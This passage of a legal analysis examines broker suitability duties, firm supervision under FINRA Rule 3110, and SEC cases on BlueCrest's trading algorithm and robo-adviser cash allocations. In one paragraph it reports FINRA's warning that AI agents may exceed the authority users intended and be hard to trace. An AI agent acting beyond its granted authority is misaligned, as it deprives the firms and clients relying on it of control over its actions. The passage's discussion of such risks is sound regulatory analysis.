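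*Hanly* is a limited precedent for the Western case. The salesmen knew that Sonics was losing money and hid it, so the court did not need to decide whether an honest broker who fails to understand what he sells is liable. The court also said that the implied promise of an adequate basis might apply less strictly when a customer sues for damages, so a regulator may be able to use *Hanly* to punish a broker more easily than a client can use it to recover her money.

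In *F.J. Kaufman and Co. of Virginia* (1989), a broker had recommended an investment strategy without being aware of its implications. The SEC held that a broker may understand the consequences of a recommendation so poorly that the recommendation is unsuitable for any investor, however rich or willing to take risks. This makes sense because a customer's wealth does not correct the broker's lack of understanding. FINRA later wrote the duty to understand a recommendation, previously found mostly in case law, into Rule 2111 as the reasonable-basis test.

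The SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Michael Frederick Siegel* (2008) applied *Kaufman* to a product that nobody could have understood from its documents. Siegel, a broker with more than 17 years' experience, had recommended a start-up that planned to sell an odour remover to pig and poultry farms. Two couples who trusted him invested $400,300 and lost it all. He admitted that he had not read the offering documents, but the SEC found that reading them would not have given him a reasonable basis for recommending the investment. They gave no interest rate and contradicted each other about repayment, so he should not have recommended it at all.

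FINRA's predecessor had fined Siegel $30,000, suspended him for a year in total and ordered him to repay the couples, partly because he had also made the sales without notifying his firm. The SEC upheld these sanctions. In 2010 a federal appeals court granted his petition against the repayment order because the SEC had not explained how directly a violation must cause a loss before the broker has to repay it, according to FindLaw's *Siegel v. SEC, No. 08-1379* (2010).

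### When an AI tool picks a single investment

If an AI tool had recommended L Bonds to one of Western's retired customers in August 2020, her broker could not have inspected the model. But he could have read GWG's prospectus, learned about the new business and the high risk, and rejected the recommendation. All the gaps in knowledge that the SEC alleged were about GWG or its bonds, so he could have filled them without knowing how the model worked.

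Existing doctrine is enough for cases like this. The tool's output resembles the anonymous report on Sonics because in both cases the broker cannot question the source or check how it reached its conclusion. *Hanly* does not require him to do either, but he must treat the report as a tip and investigate the company himself.

SEC staff guidance is consistent with this reading. The staff bulletin on care obligations lists what a professional may need to understand about an investment, including its aims, costs, volatility, possible losses, likely performance in different markets and role in the client's portfolio. The list is not exhaustive, but none of its items concern how the professional heard about the investment.

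Under *Siegel*, a broker cannot defend a recommendation by saying that nobody could have understood it, because that is a reason not to make it. Under *Hanly*, a salesman who lacks essential information should say so and explain the resulting risks, though that disclosure would not be enough under Regulation Best Interest.

### When the model is the strategy

The analogy with a bond is weaker when the broker recommends that a client let the software manage her account. Suppose the account holds ordinary shares in 200 companies, and the software replaces some of them every week. The broker could read every company's annual report and still not know why the software sold one stock and bought another. The case for the strategy depends on the software's predictions, which he cannot examine.

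The broker also has no prospectus for the AI model. Securities law requires a company that sells bonds to the public to write one, and holds the company liable for false statements in it. A vendor that licenses software to brokerage firms has no such obligation under securities law. The vendor may supply a technical description, but the broker would have to rely on the vendor's word, although he is not allowed to rely on a bond issuer's.

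An AI model can also change faster than a bond. Four of Western's brokers relied on training about an earlier bond series. A broker could make the same mistake with an AI tool by relying in November on what they learned about it in March, if the vendor had updated it in between. Nicolas and Nathanson report that FINRA has criticised firms for relying only on their experience of an issuer's previous offerings, and they recommend continued testing of AI models and controls over changes to them.

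Model updates also make it harder to explain a recommendation later. Western's customers bought their bonds in 2020 and 2021, and the case ended in 2024. Warner warns that SEC staff question brokers closely about what they understood years earlier, and advises brokers to take notes at the time. Anyone can still read an old prospectus, but a broker may be unable to rerun a model that the vendor has retired. A saved copy of the model's output would not show what the broker understood.

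### What a broker can learn without opening the model

The broker can learn some of what he is missing without looking inside the model. He can change one fact about the client and run the tool again to see whether that fact affects the recommendation. If the tool recommends the same illiquid fund whether she needs her money next month or in 20 years, it probably doesn't account for her need for cash. He may have to repeat the test several times, because some models give different answers to the same question.

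A tool's error rate is useful to a broker only if it applies to clients like the one being advised. Suppose the firm reviews 1,000 of the tool's past recommendations and judges 30 of them unsuitable, an error rate of 3%. If 100 of the recommendations were for retired people living on withdrawals, and 20 of those were unsuitable, the error rate for that group is 20%. For everyone else it is 10 in 900, or about 1.1%. A broker who knew only the overall rate would underestimate the rate for these retired clients by a factor of almost seven.

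He also needs to know the tool's limits and conflicts. A model tested only in rising markets may behave unpredictably in a crash. A model that ranks funds by what their managers pay may pass every accuracy test and still favour the firm. He would probably have to get these facts from the vendor through his firm, because rerunning the tool would not reveal them.

The broker still does not know why the model made a particular choice. The argument for requiring him to know is that the client takes the recommendation as a conclusion about her own circumstances, as *Hanly* implies. An error rate describes a group and cannot show whether the tool was wrong about her. If the broker's only basis for the recommendation is that the tool is usually right, he has investigated the tool but may not have investigated the recommendation.

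The objection to this standard is that it might be impossible to meet, and that firms would respond with explanations that merely sound plausible. Even a human analyst's answers may leave out what really persuaded her.

*Kaufman* suggests a more practical standard, because it concerns the consequences of a recommendation. Suppose the software can never borrow or put more than 40% of the account into shares, and must keep the rest in short-term Treasury bills. If the shares fell by half, the client would lose up to about 20% of her money, or $48,000 on a $240,000 account, whatever the model's reasons for choosing them. The broker can understand that consequence, explain it to her and judge whether she could bear it.

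Without such limits, the broker may have no idea how much the software could lose or how often it might trade. He would then be in the position of the broker in *Kaufman* and should not recommend the strategy to anyone, even a wealthy customer who is comfortable with risk. Even with limits, he needs evidence that the strategy is worth its cost compared with a cheap index fund, and past results may be a poor guide if the model or the market has changed.

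This standard is an inference from cases about human judgement, and no court has adopted it for AI. A broker charged with failing to understand a model could argue that he had no fair notice of what he was supposed to know. That defence would be stronger for him than for Western's brokers, who had a prospectus containing much of what they needed to know.

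## The brokerage firm's duty to supervise people who use AI

A brokerage firm must supervise its brokers, so a broker's mistake with an AI tool can mean that the firm has broken the rules too. FINRA and the SEC can punish the firm for supervising badly. A customer who wants her money back relies on other law, which can make a firm pay for the wrongs of the people who work for it.

### What Rule 3110 requires

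FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's own rules. The firm must put its procedures in writing and assign every broker to a specific supervisor. A *principal*, someone licensed to supervise, must review the firm's securities transactions and record the review in writing. The firm must also review brokers' emails and letters to customers, along with internal messages about its securities business. The firm keeps final responsibility no matter who does this work.

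A supervisory system can be reasonable even if it misses things, and firms may focus on their riskiest trades and messages. But under FINRA's commentary on the rule, merely opening a message does not count as reviewing it.

In the example of the 68-year-old client, her broker used an AI tool and moved $160,000 of her savings into a private credit fund. His supervisor would see an order that put 40% of a retired woman's savings into an investment she cannot readily sell. The supervisor could question that order without knowing anything about AI.

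A pattern across the firm is harder to notice. One broker's bad advice usually affects only his own clients, but a tool can give the same bad advice through every broker who uses it. If 20 supervisors each approve three sales of the same fund to retired clients, none of them may see anything strange, even though 60 retired clients have bought the fund on the tool's advice. To catch this, the firm would need a report that identifies which recommendations came from the tool and adds them up.

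Rule 3110 also does not specify who is responsible for the tool itself. It requires firms to supervise their "associated persons", which do not include software. A firm could assign a supervisor to every broker and still have nobody who knows when the vendor last changed the model. Britain's named-manager rules might make someone responsible for the tool, but a US firm has to assign that responsibility through its own procedures.

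### FINRA's guidance from 2024 to 2026

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) created no new requirements but reminded firms that FINRA's rules are "technology neutral." They apply whether a firm builds its own AI tool or uses someone else's, including AI features inside products it already has. A firm should evaluate a tool before deploying it. If a firm uses generative AI to supervise, for instance to review emails, its policies should address the model's reliability and accuracy.

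Because the rules are technology-neutral, firms must work out for themselves what a reasonable supervisory system looks like for a tool that may answer the same question differently at different times. In the notice, FINRA invited firms to ask it about any rule they found ambiguous.

FINRA first discussed the risks of AI agents in its oversight report for 2026, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out multistep tasks with little or no human approval. FINRA warned that agents might exceed the authority a user meant to give them, and that long chains of reasoning could make their results hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider where to require human oversight and how to track and restrict an agent's actions.

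The report gave little guidance on which of these controls a firm must have. Law firms nevertheless treated it as a reason for brokerage firms to act. DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) told them that FINRA expects them to change their written procedures where necessary as their use of technology evolves. FINRA itself was still gathering information. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Greg Ruppert, a FINRA executive, asked firms how they were approaching AI agents.

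By 7 December 2026, when FINRA published its 2027 report, a quarter of its roughly 3,184 member firms, or about 800, had reported using generative AI. FINRA warned that AI agents can compound hallucinated errors and that "limited auditability" may make the risks worse, Almazora writes. Its suggested safeguards include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems.

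The last suggestion is much more specific than anything in the 2024 notice. A firm that followed it would always have a person, or at least some other system, between the agent's choice and the trade. But following it would not guarantee that the person thought about the choice before placing the order.

### Deciding whether to allow the tool

Suppose a firm with 200 brokers, about the average for FINRA's members, wants to license a generative AI tool. Before allowing the tool, the firm has to decide what brokers may use it for, which client data they may enter, who will review the output, what the system will log and who can switch it off.

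The uses a firm permits matter because one AI tool can do many jobs. The firm might approve a tool for summarising meetings, and a broker might then ask it what a client should buy. A written ban on that question would help, but a technical block would be more reliable.

*SEC scrutiny pushes advisors to vet AI tools before examiners ask* (Randall, 2026) describes a checklist that grades AI tools by the harm they could do. The checklist recommends moderate supervision for meeting transcripts, and regular checks of explanation, accuracy and governance for portfolio recommendations. The grading is sensible, although DeepVest, the company behind the checklist, sells an AI platform to financial advisers and has an interest in making general-purpose tools look risky.

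The firm can test for itself whether the tool gives the same answer to the same question in different sessions, which is one of DeepVest's questions. It could enter the 68-year-old's profile in 50 separate sessions. If the tool recommended the credit fund 35 times and Treasury bonds 15 times, the advice she received would depend partly on chance. A supervisor who knew this could hardly accept "the tool recommended it" as a broker's reason for a recommendation.

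A firm that bans AI still has to supervise brokers who use it on their own phones. Debevoise advises firms to consider training staff and giving them approved tools, to reduce use outside the firm's systems ("off-channel" use). In September 2022, 16 Wall Street firms agreed to pay the SEC more than $1.1 billion in penalties because their staff had discussed business in private text messages that the firms did not keep. A broker who pastes a client's financial details into a personal chatbot account leaves the same gap in the firm's records and may also expose the client's private data.

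Shaw (2026) reports in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* that few firms have adopted clear policies on human oversight of AI.

### Who reads what the broker sends

If the broker uses the tool to write an email to one client, the email is *correspondence*, which the firm can review after he sends it. If he sends it to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, it is a *retail communication*, and a principal must generally approve it before he sends it. FINRA applies the same standards of fairness and accuracy whether a person or a machine wrote the content.

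Generative AI blurs this distinction. A broker could ask it for 500 letters about the credit fund, each adapted to a different client. The letters might make the same argument in mostly different words. If the firm treated them as 500 separate pieces of correspondence, it could send them without advance approval, although they amount to a sales campaign. It would be safer for a principal to approve the instructions and a sample of the letters before any go out.

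Volume is a problem even for ordinary emails. If each of the 200 brokers sends 30 AI-drafted emails a day, the firm sends 6,000. Reading them all at two minutes each would take 200 hours, a full eight-hour day for 25 people. Reading a random 5% would take only ten hours. But if 1% of the emails contained a serious error, the sample would include about three of the 60 bad emails sent each day.

FINRA allows the firm to have another AI model read the rest, subject to the conditions in its 2024 notice. But two similar models may miss the same errors. A model that invents a withdrawal right when it summarises a fund's brochure may also fail to flag an email that mentions that right. The reviewing model should therefore compare the email with the brochure itself, and the firm should test it on emails with known errors.

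### What the records could show later

SEC rules require brokerage firms to keep copies of their business communications for at least three years. Firms must keep the information they collect from retail customers under Regulation Best Interest for at least six years. FINRA suggests that firms monitor AI tools by storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version they used and when.

| Record | Must the firm keep it? | What it could show |
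|---|---|---|
| Client's profile | Yes | What the firm knew about her |
| Prompt and output | FINRA suggests it; SEC rules may require it if it counts as a business communication | What the broker told the tool and what it returned |
| Model version | FINRA suggests it | Whether the vendor had changed the tool |
| Broker's email to the client | Yes | What he told her about the fund |
| Broker's reasons | Not for every recommendation | What he understood at the time |
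| Supervisor's review of the sale | Yes | Who approved it and when |

Suppose an examiner looks into the 68-year-old's purchase two years later. If the broker wrote "wants more income" in the prompt and left out that she lives on withdrawals, he caused at least part of the problem. If he entered the withdrawals and the tool failed to account for them, he should have noticed the problem in the output, and the firm must explain why its tests missed the fault. Other clients' logs would show whether the tool repeated the mistake.

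Without the prompt and output, the examiner would have only a profile, an email and an order, all of which point to the broker. The broker might say he had read in the tool's output that the client could withdraw at any time, but he couldn't prove it. A firm that logs prompts and outputs therefore protects its brokers as well as its clients.

FINRA's arbitration forum accepts claims up to six years after the event, so a firm that keeps prompts for only three years may have deleted them before a customer complains. The vendor may also have retired the model by then. Keeping AI logs for six years would solve most of this problem at little cost, but the firm would have to store sensitive client data for longer.

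### How the SEC punishes a failure to supervise

Under the Securities Exchange Act, the SEC can sanction a firm that fails to reasonably supervise someone who breaks securities law. It can censure the firm, restrict its business, suspend it for up to a year, revoke its registration or seek fines. Individual supervisors face similar sanctions.

The Act also contains a *safe harbour*, which protects a firm or supervisor from this charge under two conditions. The firm must have procedures, and a system for applying them, that would reasonably be expected to "prevent and detect, insofar as practicable" the violation. The supervisor must also have reasonably carried out his duties under that system, with no reasonable cause to believe that others were ignoring it.

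Suppose the firm's procedures require a supervisor to review every AI-assisted recommendation of an illiquid fund. One supervisor asks the broker why this client can do without the money, gets a detailed but false answer, and approves the sale. He may well be protected. Another supervisor approves 400 recommendations in an afternoon, spending 30 seconds on each. He would struggle to show that he had followed the firm's procedures.

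The SEC's power applies only if another person committed a violation. Software is not a person in this sense, so an AI tool's error is not enough by itself. Usually the broker who relayed the error will have broken a rule, or the firm will have done so directly. FINRA does not need another person's violation, because a firm can violate Rule 3110 just by having a poor supervisory system.

FINRA's 2021 settlement with the app-based brokerage Robinhood Financial describes a clear failure to supervise automation. Options are contracts that can lose money very quickly, so firms must check that a customer is suited to trading them. Robinhood left most of that work to programs it called "option account approval bots", with limited oversight by principals. FINRA found that the bots often relied on inconsistent or illogical information, and that the firm approved thousands of customers who failed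 its own criteria or whose accounts showed warning signs.

FINRA also found that Robinhood had failed to supervise the technology it used to take and execute orders, which broke down repeatedly. Robinhood agreed to pay a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million in restitution to customers, without admitting or denying the findings. This was the largest financial penalty FINRA had ever ordered. Part of it was for giving customers false information, so we don't know how large a penalty for the bots alone would have been. The bots were simple programs, and FINRA held the firm responsible for them without needing a special rule about algorithms.

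### How a customer recovers from the firm

Two legal doctrines can make the firm pay for a broker's wrong. Section 20(a) of the Exchange Act creates *control-person liability*, which makes anyone who controls a violator liable to the same extent as the violator. A controlling person can avoid liability by proving that it acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. Under agency law, an employer must also pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, and the employer's good faith is no defence.

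In *Hollinger v. Titan Capital Corp.* (1990), a case about a salesman who had taken clients' money, a federal appeals court held that a brokerage firm is a controlling person of its registered representatives, even if it treats them as independent contractors. To prove good faith, the firm must show that it both maintained and enforced a reasonable system of supervision.

But control-person liability may not help the 68-year-old much. It requires the broker himself to be liable to her under the Exchange Act, which usually means he committed fraud. A broker who sincerely trusted a faulty AI tool probably did not commit fraud. She also has no right to sue under Regulation Best Interest. Her better claim is that he was negligent and that his firm must pay for his negligence.

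She would normally bring that claim in FINRA arbitration. FINRA's rules let a customer insist on it even if her account agreement does not require it. Suppose the credit fund has lost $38,000, or 25% of the $152,000 she put into it. Adding the $8,000 sales charge, she claims $46,000. A claim of this size normally goes to a single arbitrator, who decides it from the documents unless she asks for a hearing. The prompt, the output and the supervisor's sign-off could then be most of the evidence about how the firm chose her investment.

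Her lawyer would have to know to ask for the AI logs. FINRA's standard lists of documents for customer cases include brokers' notes and firms' supervisory procedures, but a request that names the logs would be harder for the firm to avoid. If the firm cannot produce them, the arbitrator may draw an unfavourable conclusion, especially if the firm's own policy required it to keep them.

Arbitration can compensate a customer, but it gives other customers little guidance about their own claims. Most cases end in private settlements, and arbitrators need not give reasons unless both sides request them. Several customers could win claims over the same AI tool without any public explanation of what was wrong with it. A customer who wins may also not receive the money. FINRA can suspend a firm or broker who fails to pay an award, but it does not pay the award itself.

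### What SEC examiners plan to check

The SEC (2026) listed brokerage firms' supervision among its examination priorities for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. It also listed "super intelligence", the term federal agencies must use for AI under a September executive order. According to Randall, examiners will assess whether firms' use of AI fits their existing compliance and supervisory frameworks.

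Almazora reports that examiners reviewing brokers' recommendations will focus on costs, reasonably available alternatives, and advice to change account types or roll over retirement savings. An examiner could therefore ask the firm to show which alternatives its AI tool evaluated for the 68-year-old.

AI advice is only part of the SEC's interest in AI. Hunter (2026), in *Six Takeaways From the SEC’s 2027 Exam Priorities*, cites the law firm MoFo's view that the SEC's emphasis has moved from what firms say about their use of AI towards how they protect themselves against AI-enabled threats, such as deepfakes. Hunter also reports that examiners will use AI tools themselves and, in another law firm's words, "may simply find more". Software could compare thousands of recommendations and detect the 60 retired clients in the same fund, a pattern no single supervisor had spotted.

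Examiners can refer what they find to the SEC's enforcement staff, but punishment is far from certain. The SEC oversees more than 34,000 registered firms and other entities. In fiscal 2026 it brought 348 enforcement actions, continuing a decline, and obtained about $1.1 billion, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The agency's leaders say they do not measure success by these numbers. FINRA examines and disciplines brokerage firms separately, so the SEC figures understate a firm's total risk of discipline.

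### When procedures become paperwork

Written procedures can protect a firm while leaving its brokers exposed. Suppose the policy is "Brokers must verify all AI output before use", and every broker signs it once a year. The firm also expects each broker to prepare 40 recommendations a day with the tool. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the policy requires more than 13 hours of checking a day, so brokers will skip most of it. When a client loses money, the firm can show that the broker broke a signed promise, and the broker becomes something close to Elish's moral crumple zone.

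The law gives that firm less protection than it might expect. The safe harbour requires a working system, and a firm that set an impossible workload had reason to know that brokers were skipping the checks. *Hollinger* rejects the same defence in customers' claims, and under agency law even excellent procedures would not excuse an employer from paying for a broker's negligence. Compliance writers say much the same about examinations. Hoyle (2026) warns that well-drafted documents offer no protection if they exist "primarily on paper", and Hunter reads the 2027 priorities the same way.

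This reply is convincing about the firm, but it does little to help the broker. Proving that the firm supervised badly makes the firm accountable too without excusing him, because he owes his own duty to the client. If the firm supervised him reasonably, he may be the only one a regulator punishes. That is fair only if the firm gave him enough time and information to reject a bad recommendation.

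Logs can help show whether it did. If brokers accepted 9,990 of the tool's last 10,000 recommendations, typically within 15 seconds, they were probably not checking them. A high acceptance rate alone proves less, since the tool might be very good. The firm could test whether brokers were checking by planting 50 plainly unsuitable recommendations and blocking any they approved from reaching clients. If brokers approved 45 of them, the firm would know its policy was not working. Unless it then fixed the problem, it would find it very hard to claim the safe harbour.

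## Firms that misstated whether people or algorithms were deciding

A client can ask how a firm checks its software only if she knows that software is making decisions about her money. In three cases between 2020 and 2026, the SEC found that an investment adviser had misdescribed how it made those decisions. BlueCrest, a British hedge fund manager, advertised its skilled traders after moving many of them to another fund and replacing them with an algorithm. Schwab and Ally Invest made roughly the opposite misstatement about their robo-advisers. They attributed the cash in clients' portfolios to an investment method, when the cash was there at least partly to earn the firms income.

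Each case ended in a *settled order*, an SEC decision that the firm accepts, usually without admitting or denying the findings. No court has reviewed the SEC's findings in these cases.

### The algorithm that copied BlueCrest's traders

BlueCrest's flagship fund for outside investors traded mostly in bond markets and held $14.5 billion at its peak. In October 2011 the firm opened another fund for its own partners and employees. The SEC (2020) found that the two funds' main strategies overlapped, and that BlueCrest moved most of its highest-performing traders from the clients' fund to the insiders' fund. In a separate case, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reported that 17 traders had moved by October 2012 and 28 by the end of 2015 (*Final Notice*, 2025).

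These transfers left a gap in the clients' fund. A large hedge fund gives each trader a notional amount of capital, which determines how much risk they may take. Traders' gains and losses partly offset each other, so these amounts can add up to more than the fund owns. BlueCrest aimed to allocate about 1.5 times the fund's actual capital. A $10 billion fund would allocate $15 billion, and if traders with $4.5 billion of that left, the fund would take much less risk than its investors expected.

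BlueCrest used software called Rates Management Trading (RMT) to make up for the traders it had moved. Seward & Kissel write that, in the SEC's view, the firm could not have moved so many traders and kept up the client fund's allocations without RMT. The FCA quotes an internal description of RMT as a tool to "keep the [External Fund] alive with some risk in it".

RMT copied trades from a selection of BlueCrest's human traders, including some who now worked for the insiders' fund, rather than forming its own view of the market. Staff gave each trader a weight, typically between zero and two, that set how much of the trader's activity to track. Staff often left out options, inflation trades and trades opened and closed on the same day, because these were hard or expensive to copy. The weights and exclusions defined a target portfolio, and the software then searched for a cheaper set of trades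 that would earn about as much. Staff could review the software's choices and intervene. RMT traded at least one day after the people it copied.

The delay reduced the fund's profits. Suppose a trader buys a bond at $100 and sells it a week later at $101. By the day after she buys, other investors have seen the same opportunity and the price has reached $100.30. RMT buys at that price and sells at $100.80 the day after she sells. She makes $1 and the clients' fund makes 50 cents. The shortfall would be greater in a volatile market, where a day-old decision may already be wrong.

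BlueCrest knew about this cost and expected RMT to capture only 70% to 80% of the profits of the traders it copied. According to a report on the first year, RMT sometimes performed as if it were three days behind, and each day cost 8% of the profit. Three days would cost 24%, which is within the 20% to 30% loss that BlueCrest expected. Debevoise's *Regulatory Risks for Not Disclosing Trading Algorithms* (2021) adds that BlueCrest had decided against copying trades in real time because of the expense. RMT typically missed its profit target by $25 million a month.

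The worst month was June 2013, when US Treasury yields jumped after the Federal Reserve signalled that it would buy fewer bonds. The clients' fund lost about $305.5 million, including $137 million through RMT. The insiders' fund, which had also been using RMT, cut its allocation to the software by almost $3 billion in July and stopped using it in August. The clients' fund kept using it, and by October RMT had almost 30% of that fund's capital. Its share later reached 52%, according to Debevoise.

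The insiders' fund had another reason to withdraw, because it had just failed a test of whether it had enough cash. RMT had made money in 2012, and it lost the clients' fund only about $4.3 million in 2013. But BlueCrest's executives had stopped using the algorithm for their own money while giving it more of their clients' money, and the clients did not know it existed.

### What BlueCrest hid, and who gained

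In its marketing materials, BlueCrest praised its traders for managing the clients' fund actively and "in real time". When it told investors how many traders the fund had, it included people who had moved to the insiders' fund but whose trades RMT still copied. It told the fund's three independent directors that an algorithmic "project" was in early development, although the software was already trading. The firm warned in the prospectus that its employees "may" work for a proprietary fund, when many already did.

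In this case, the sales staff were the people who presented the firm's funds to investors. Before the insiders' fund opened, senior members of the sales team had argued for being "out front" with investors about it. The firm instead told the team to avoid the subject "unless absolutely necessary" and wrote answers for them to use if anyone asked. In its prepared answers about RMT, from around September 2013, the firm described the software as "complementary" to the traders and said that it had contributed positively since its introduction. It also told staff not to reveal the software's returns, how much capital it had or how it worked. A salesperson who followed these instructions could not have explained the fund's results honestly.

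BlueCrest's executives gained because they owned 93% of the insiders' fund and decided which traders worked for it. Their stake in it peaked at $1.79 billion, compared with about $619 million in the clients' fund. The firm also kept more of any performance fee the algorithm earned, because it did not have to pay a trader a share of the profits.

That second incentive could exist at any firm that replaces people with software. Suppose a trader makes $100 million for a fund that charges 20% of profits. The firm collects $20 million, pays her $12 million and keeps $8 million, and the investors get $80 million. If an algorithm replaces her and makes only $76 million, the firm collects $15.2 million and keeps all of it before running costs. That is nearly twice what it kept with the trader, although the investors now get only $60.8 million.

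A consultant who assessed funds for investors found out about the insiders' fund by accident in January 2014. BlueCrest did not answer all of the consultant's questions, so the consultant lowered its rating of the firm's disclosure, and the press reported the story. Many investors withdrew their money. By December 2015, when BlueCrest closed the clients' fund to outside investment, the fund had shrunk to $2.2 billion.

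BlueCrest agreed to pay $170 million, all of which goes to investors. Actuarial Post's *FCA secures USD 101 million redress for BlueCrest investors* reports that the SEC's plan compensates US investors for the management fees they paid. Those fees are different from the profits they would have made if the traders had stayed. In October 2025, almost ten years after the events, the FCA publicly censured BlueCrest's UK business and required it to pay $101 million to investors outside the US. The FCA took this payment into account when it decided not to impose a fine.

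Neither regulator charged an individual in these settlements, and the FCA said it was criticising only the UK business. However, BlueCrest's principals have owned the whole firm since 2011, so they probably bore the cost of its payments. At a public company, shareholders would bear most of the cost, and few of them would have been involved in the decision.

### The cash in two robo-advisers

Schwab's robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, charged no advisory fee and kept part of each client's portfolio in cash. Schwab moved this cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned on the loans and the interest it paid to clients.

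From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab's official disclosures said that the amount of cash in its robo-adviser portfolios came from a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology". But Schwab's own data showed that the cash would lower clients' returns under most market conditions without reducing their risk, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's enforcement director, said that Schwab had claimed to use "sophisticated economic algorithms" when the amount depended on how much the company wanted to make. The phrase about algorithms is Grewal's summary and does not appear in the quoted disclosures.

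Schwab replied that it had addressed these matters years earlier and had designed the service partly to help clients get through volatile markets, according to Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million*.

In September 2019, Ally Invest began offering a robo-adviser account with no advisory fee, partly to attract novice investors. It put 30% of each account in cash. A clearing broker, an outside firm that held the clients' assets, deposited the cash at several banks, including Ally's own, and collected interest on it. It paid part of that interest to Ally's brokerage firm as a rebate. Ally's bank also earned money by lending its share of the deposits.

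The SEC accepts in *In the Matter of Ally Invest Advisors Inc* (2026) that Ally Invest considered several factors when it chose to hold 30% in cash, including replacing the revenue it had lost by charging no fee. Ally Invest told clients that the cash was a buffer against risk but did not disclose the revenue motive until August 2025. For three years it recommended this no-fee account by default to anyone opening a robo-adviser account.

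Until October 2022, Ally Invest also said that its portfolio management used Modern Portfolio Theory. The theory is a mathematical way to choose investments that offer the highest expected return for a given level of risk, taking into account how their prices move together. The firm applied it only to the other 70% of each account. The software may have worked as intended on that portion, but people had already decided what to do with the rest.

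### What the idle cash costs a client

Suppose a client's $20,000 account holds 30%, or $6,000, in cash. If the cash earns five percentage points less than the rest of her portfolio, she forgoes $300 in a year. An advisory fee of 0.25% on the whole account would cost her $50. The account without a fee is six times as expensive, although no charge for the cash would appear on her statement. Even if the gap in returns were only one percentage point, she would forgo $60, still more than the fee.

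The difference grows over time. If her investments earn 7% a year and her cash earns 2%, the account without a fee grows at 5.5% and reaches about $34,160 after ten years. A fully invested account that earned 7% and charged 0.25% would reach about $38,430, or about $4,270 more.

Cash also reduces risk, so some of that money is the price of a safer portfolio. If her investments fell by 20% in a year while cash earned 2%, she would lose $2,680, compared with $4,000 in a fully invested account. A fair comparison needs two portfolios with the same risk. The SEC's finding against Schwab is stronger than its finding against Ally Invest because, in Schwab's data, portfolios with more cash did worse even at the same risk. The SEC did not find that Ally Invest's clients would have done better with less cash at the same risk.

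The firm may also gain much less than the client gives up. If Ally's companies earned two percentage points on the client's $6,000, they would receive $120, while she would forgo $300. If she didn't want the extra safety, both sides would be better off with a $200 fee instead.

### The three orders compared

| | BlueCrest | Schwab | Ally Invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of order | 8 December 2020 | 13 June 2022 | 23 March 2026 |
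| Period | October 2011 to December 2015 | March 2015 to November 2018 | September 2019 to August 2025 |
| Advisers Act sections | 206(2) and 206(4) | 206(2) and 206(4) | 206(2) |
| Other law | Securities Act, section 17(a)(2) and (3) | None | None |
| Repayment with interest | $132.7 million | About $52 million | None |
| Penalty | $37.3 million | $135 million | $500,000 |
| Who gets the money | Investors | Clients | US Treasury |
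| Individuals charged | None | None | None |

Each firm also accepted a censure (a formal reprimand) and an order not to violate the same provisions again. Schwab had to hire an independent consultant to review its disclosures, advertising and marketing.

Section 206(4) lets the SEC write specific rules against fraud. One of the rules it applied to BlueCrest protects investors in a fund, who need a separate rule because the adviser's legal client is the fund itself. Another rule requires advisers to have written compliance policies, and the SEC found that all three Schwab companies it charged had violated it. One had also violated a rule on advertising.

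Ally Invest's clients receive no money under the order, and the firm only had to send a copy of it to each client affected. In August 2025 the firm had 79,943 advisory clients and $1.389 billion under management, or about $17,400 per client. The $20,000 account above is therefore close to its average. If 10,000 clients each missed out on $300 a year, the total would be $3 million a year, six times the penalty.

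The clients could try to sue, and Ally Invest has agreed not to use its penalty to reduce any damages it owes them. But the Supreme Court held in *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979) that clients cannot sue for damages under section 206, so they need another legal basis, and those claims may fail too. On 7 June 2022, six days before the SEC announced its order against Schwab, a federal judge in California dismissed a class action accusing the same robo-adviser of breaching its fiduciary duty, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Slams Schwab for $186M Over Misleading No Hidden Fee Ads, Filings* (2022).

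### Why the SEC did not need to prove intent

The SEC could find against Ally Invest without showing that anyone there meant to deceive clients. Section 206(2) forbids any practice that "operates as a fraud or deceit" on a client, wording that concerns the practice's effect rather than the adviser's purpose. Section 206(1), which forbids schemes to defraud, requires the SEC to prove *scienter*, meaning an intent to deceive or, in most courts, extreme recklessness.

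The distinction goes back to *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963). An adviser had bought shares shortly before recommending them in its newsletter, then sold them when the recommendation pushed up the price. The Supreme Court held that the SEC did not have to prove intent to injure clients. It reasoned that Congress wanted advisers to reveal conflicts of interest so that clients could judge whether the advice was disinterested. In *SEC v. Steadman* (1992), a federal appeals court confirmed that section 206(2) does not require scienter, so negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, is enough.

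A negligence rule is well suited to decisions that many people make together. Suppose a finance team chooses a 30% cash allocation to replace lost fees, and the marketing team, unaware of this, writes that a scientific method builds the portfolios. Nobody has lied, and the firm might escape liability under a rule that required intent, because no single person knew both facts. Under a negligence rule, the SEC can ask whether a careful firm would have checked the marketing team's statement with the finance team.

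Software has no intent that a court would recognise, so where the law depends on someone's state of mind, a court has to decide whose to examine. In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd*, a case about mistaken trades between computers, a Singapore court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the relevant code. According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons in *AI-powered investments* (2019), the court did so because the program was "largely deterministic", and a system that learns for itself might lead to a different answer. Under a negligence rule, a court could look instead at how carefully the firm had tested and described its system.

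The SEC found that Ally Invest acted "willfully", which in this part of the Advisers Act means only that the firm knew what it was doing, whether or not it knew it was breaking the law.

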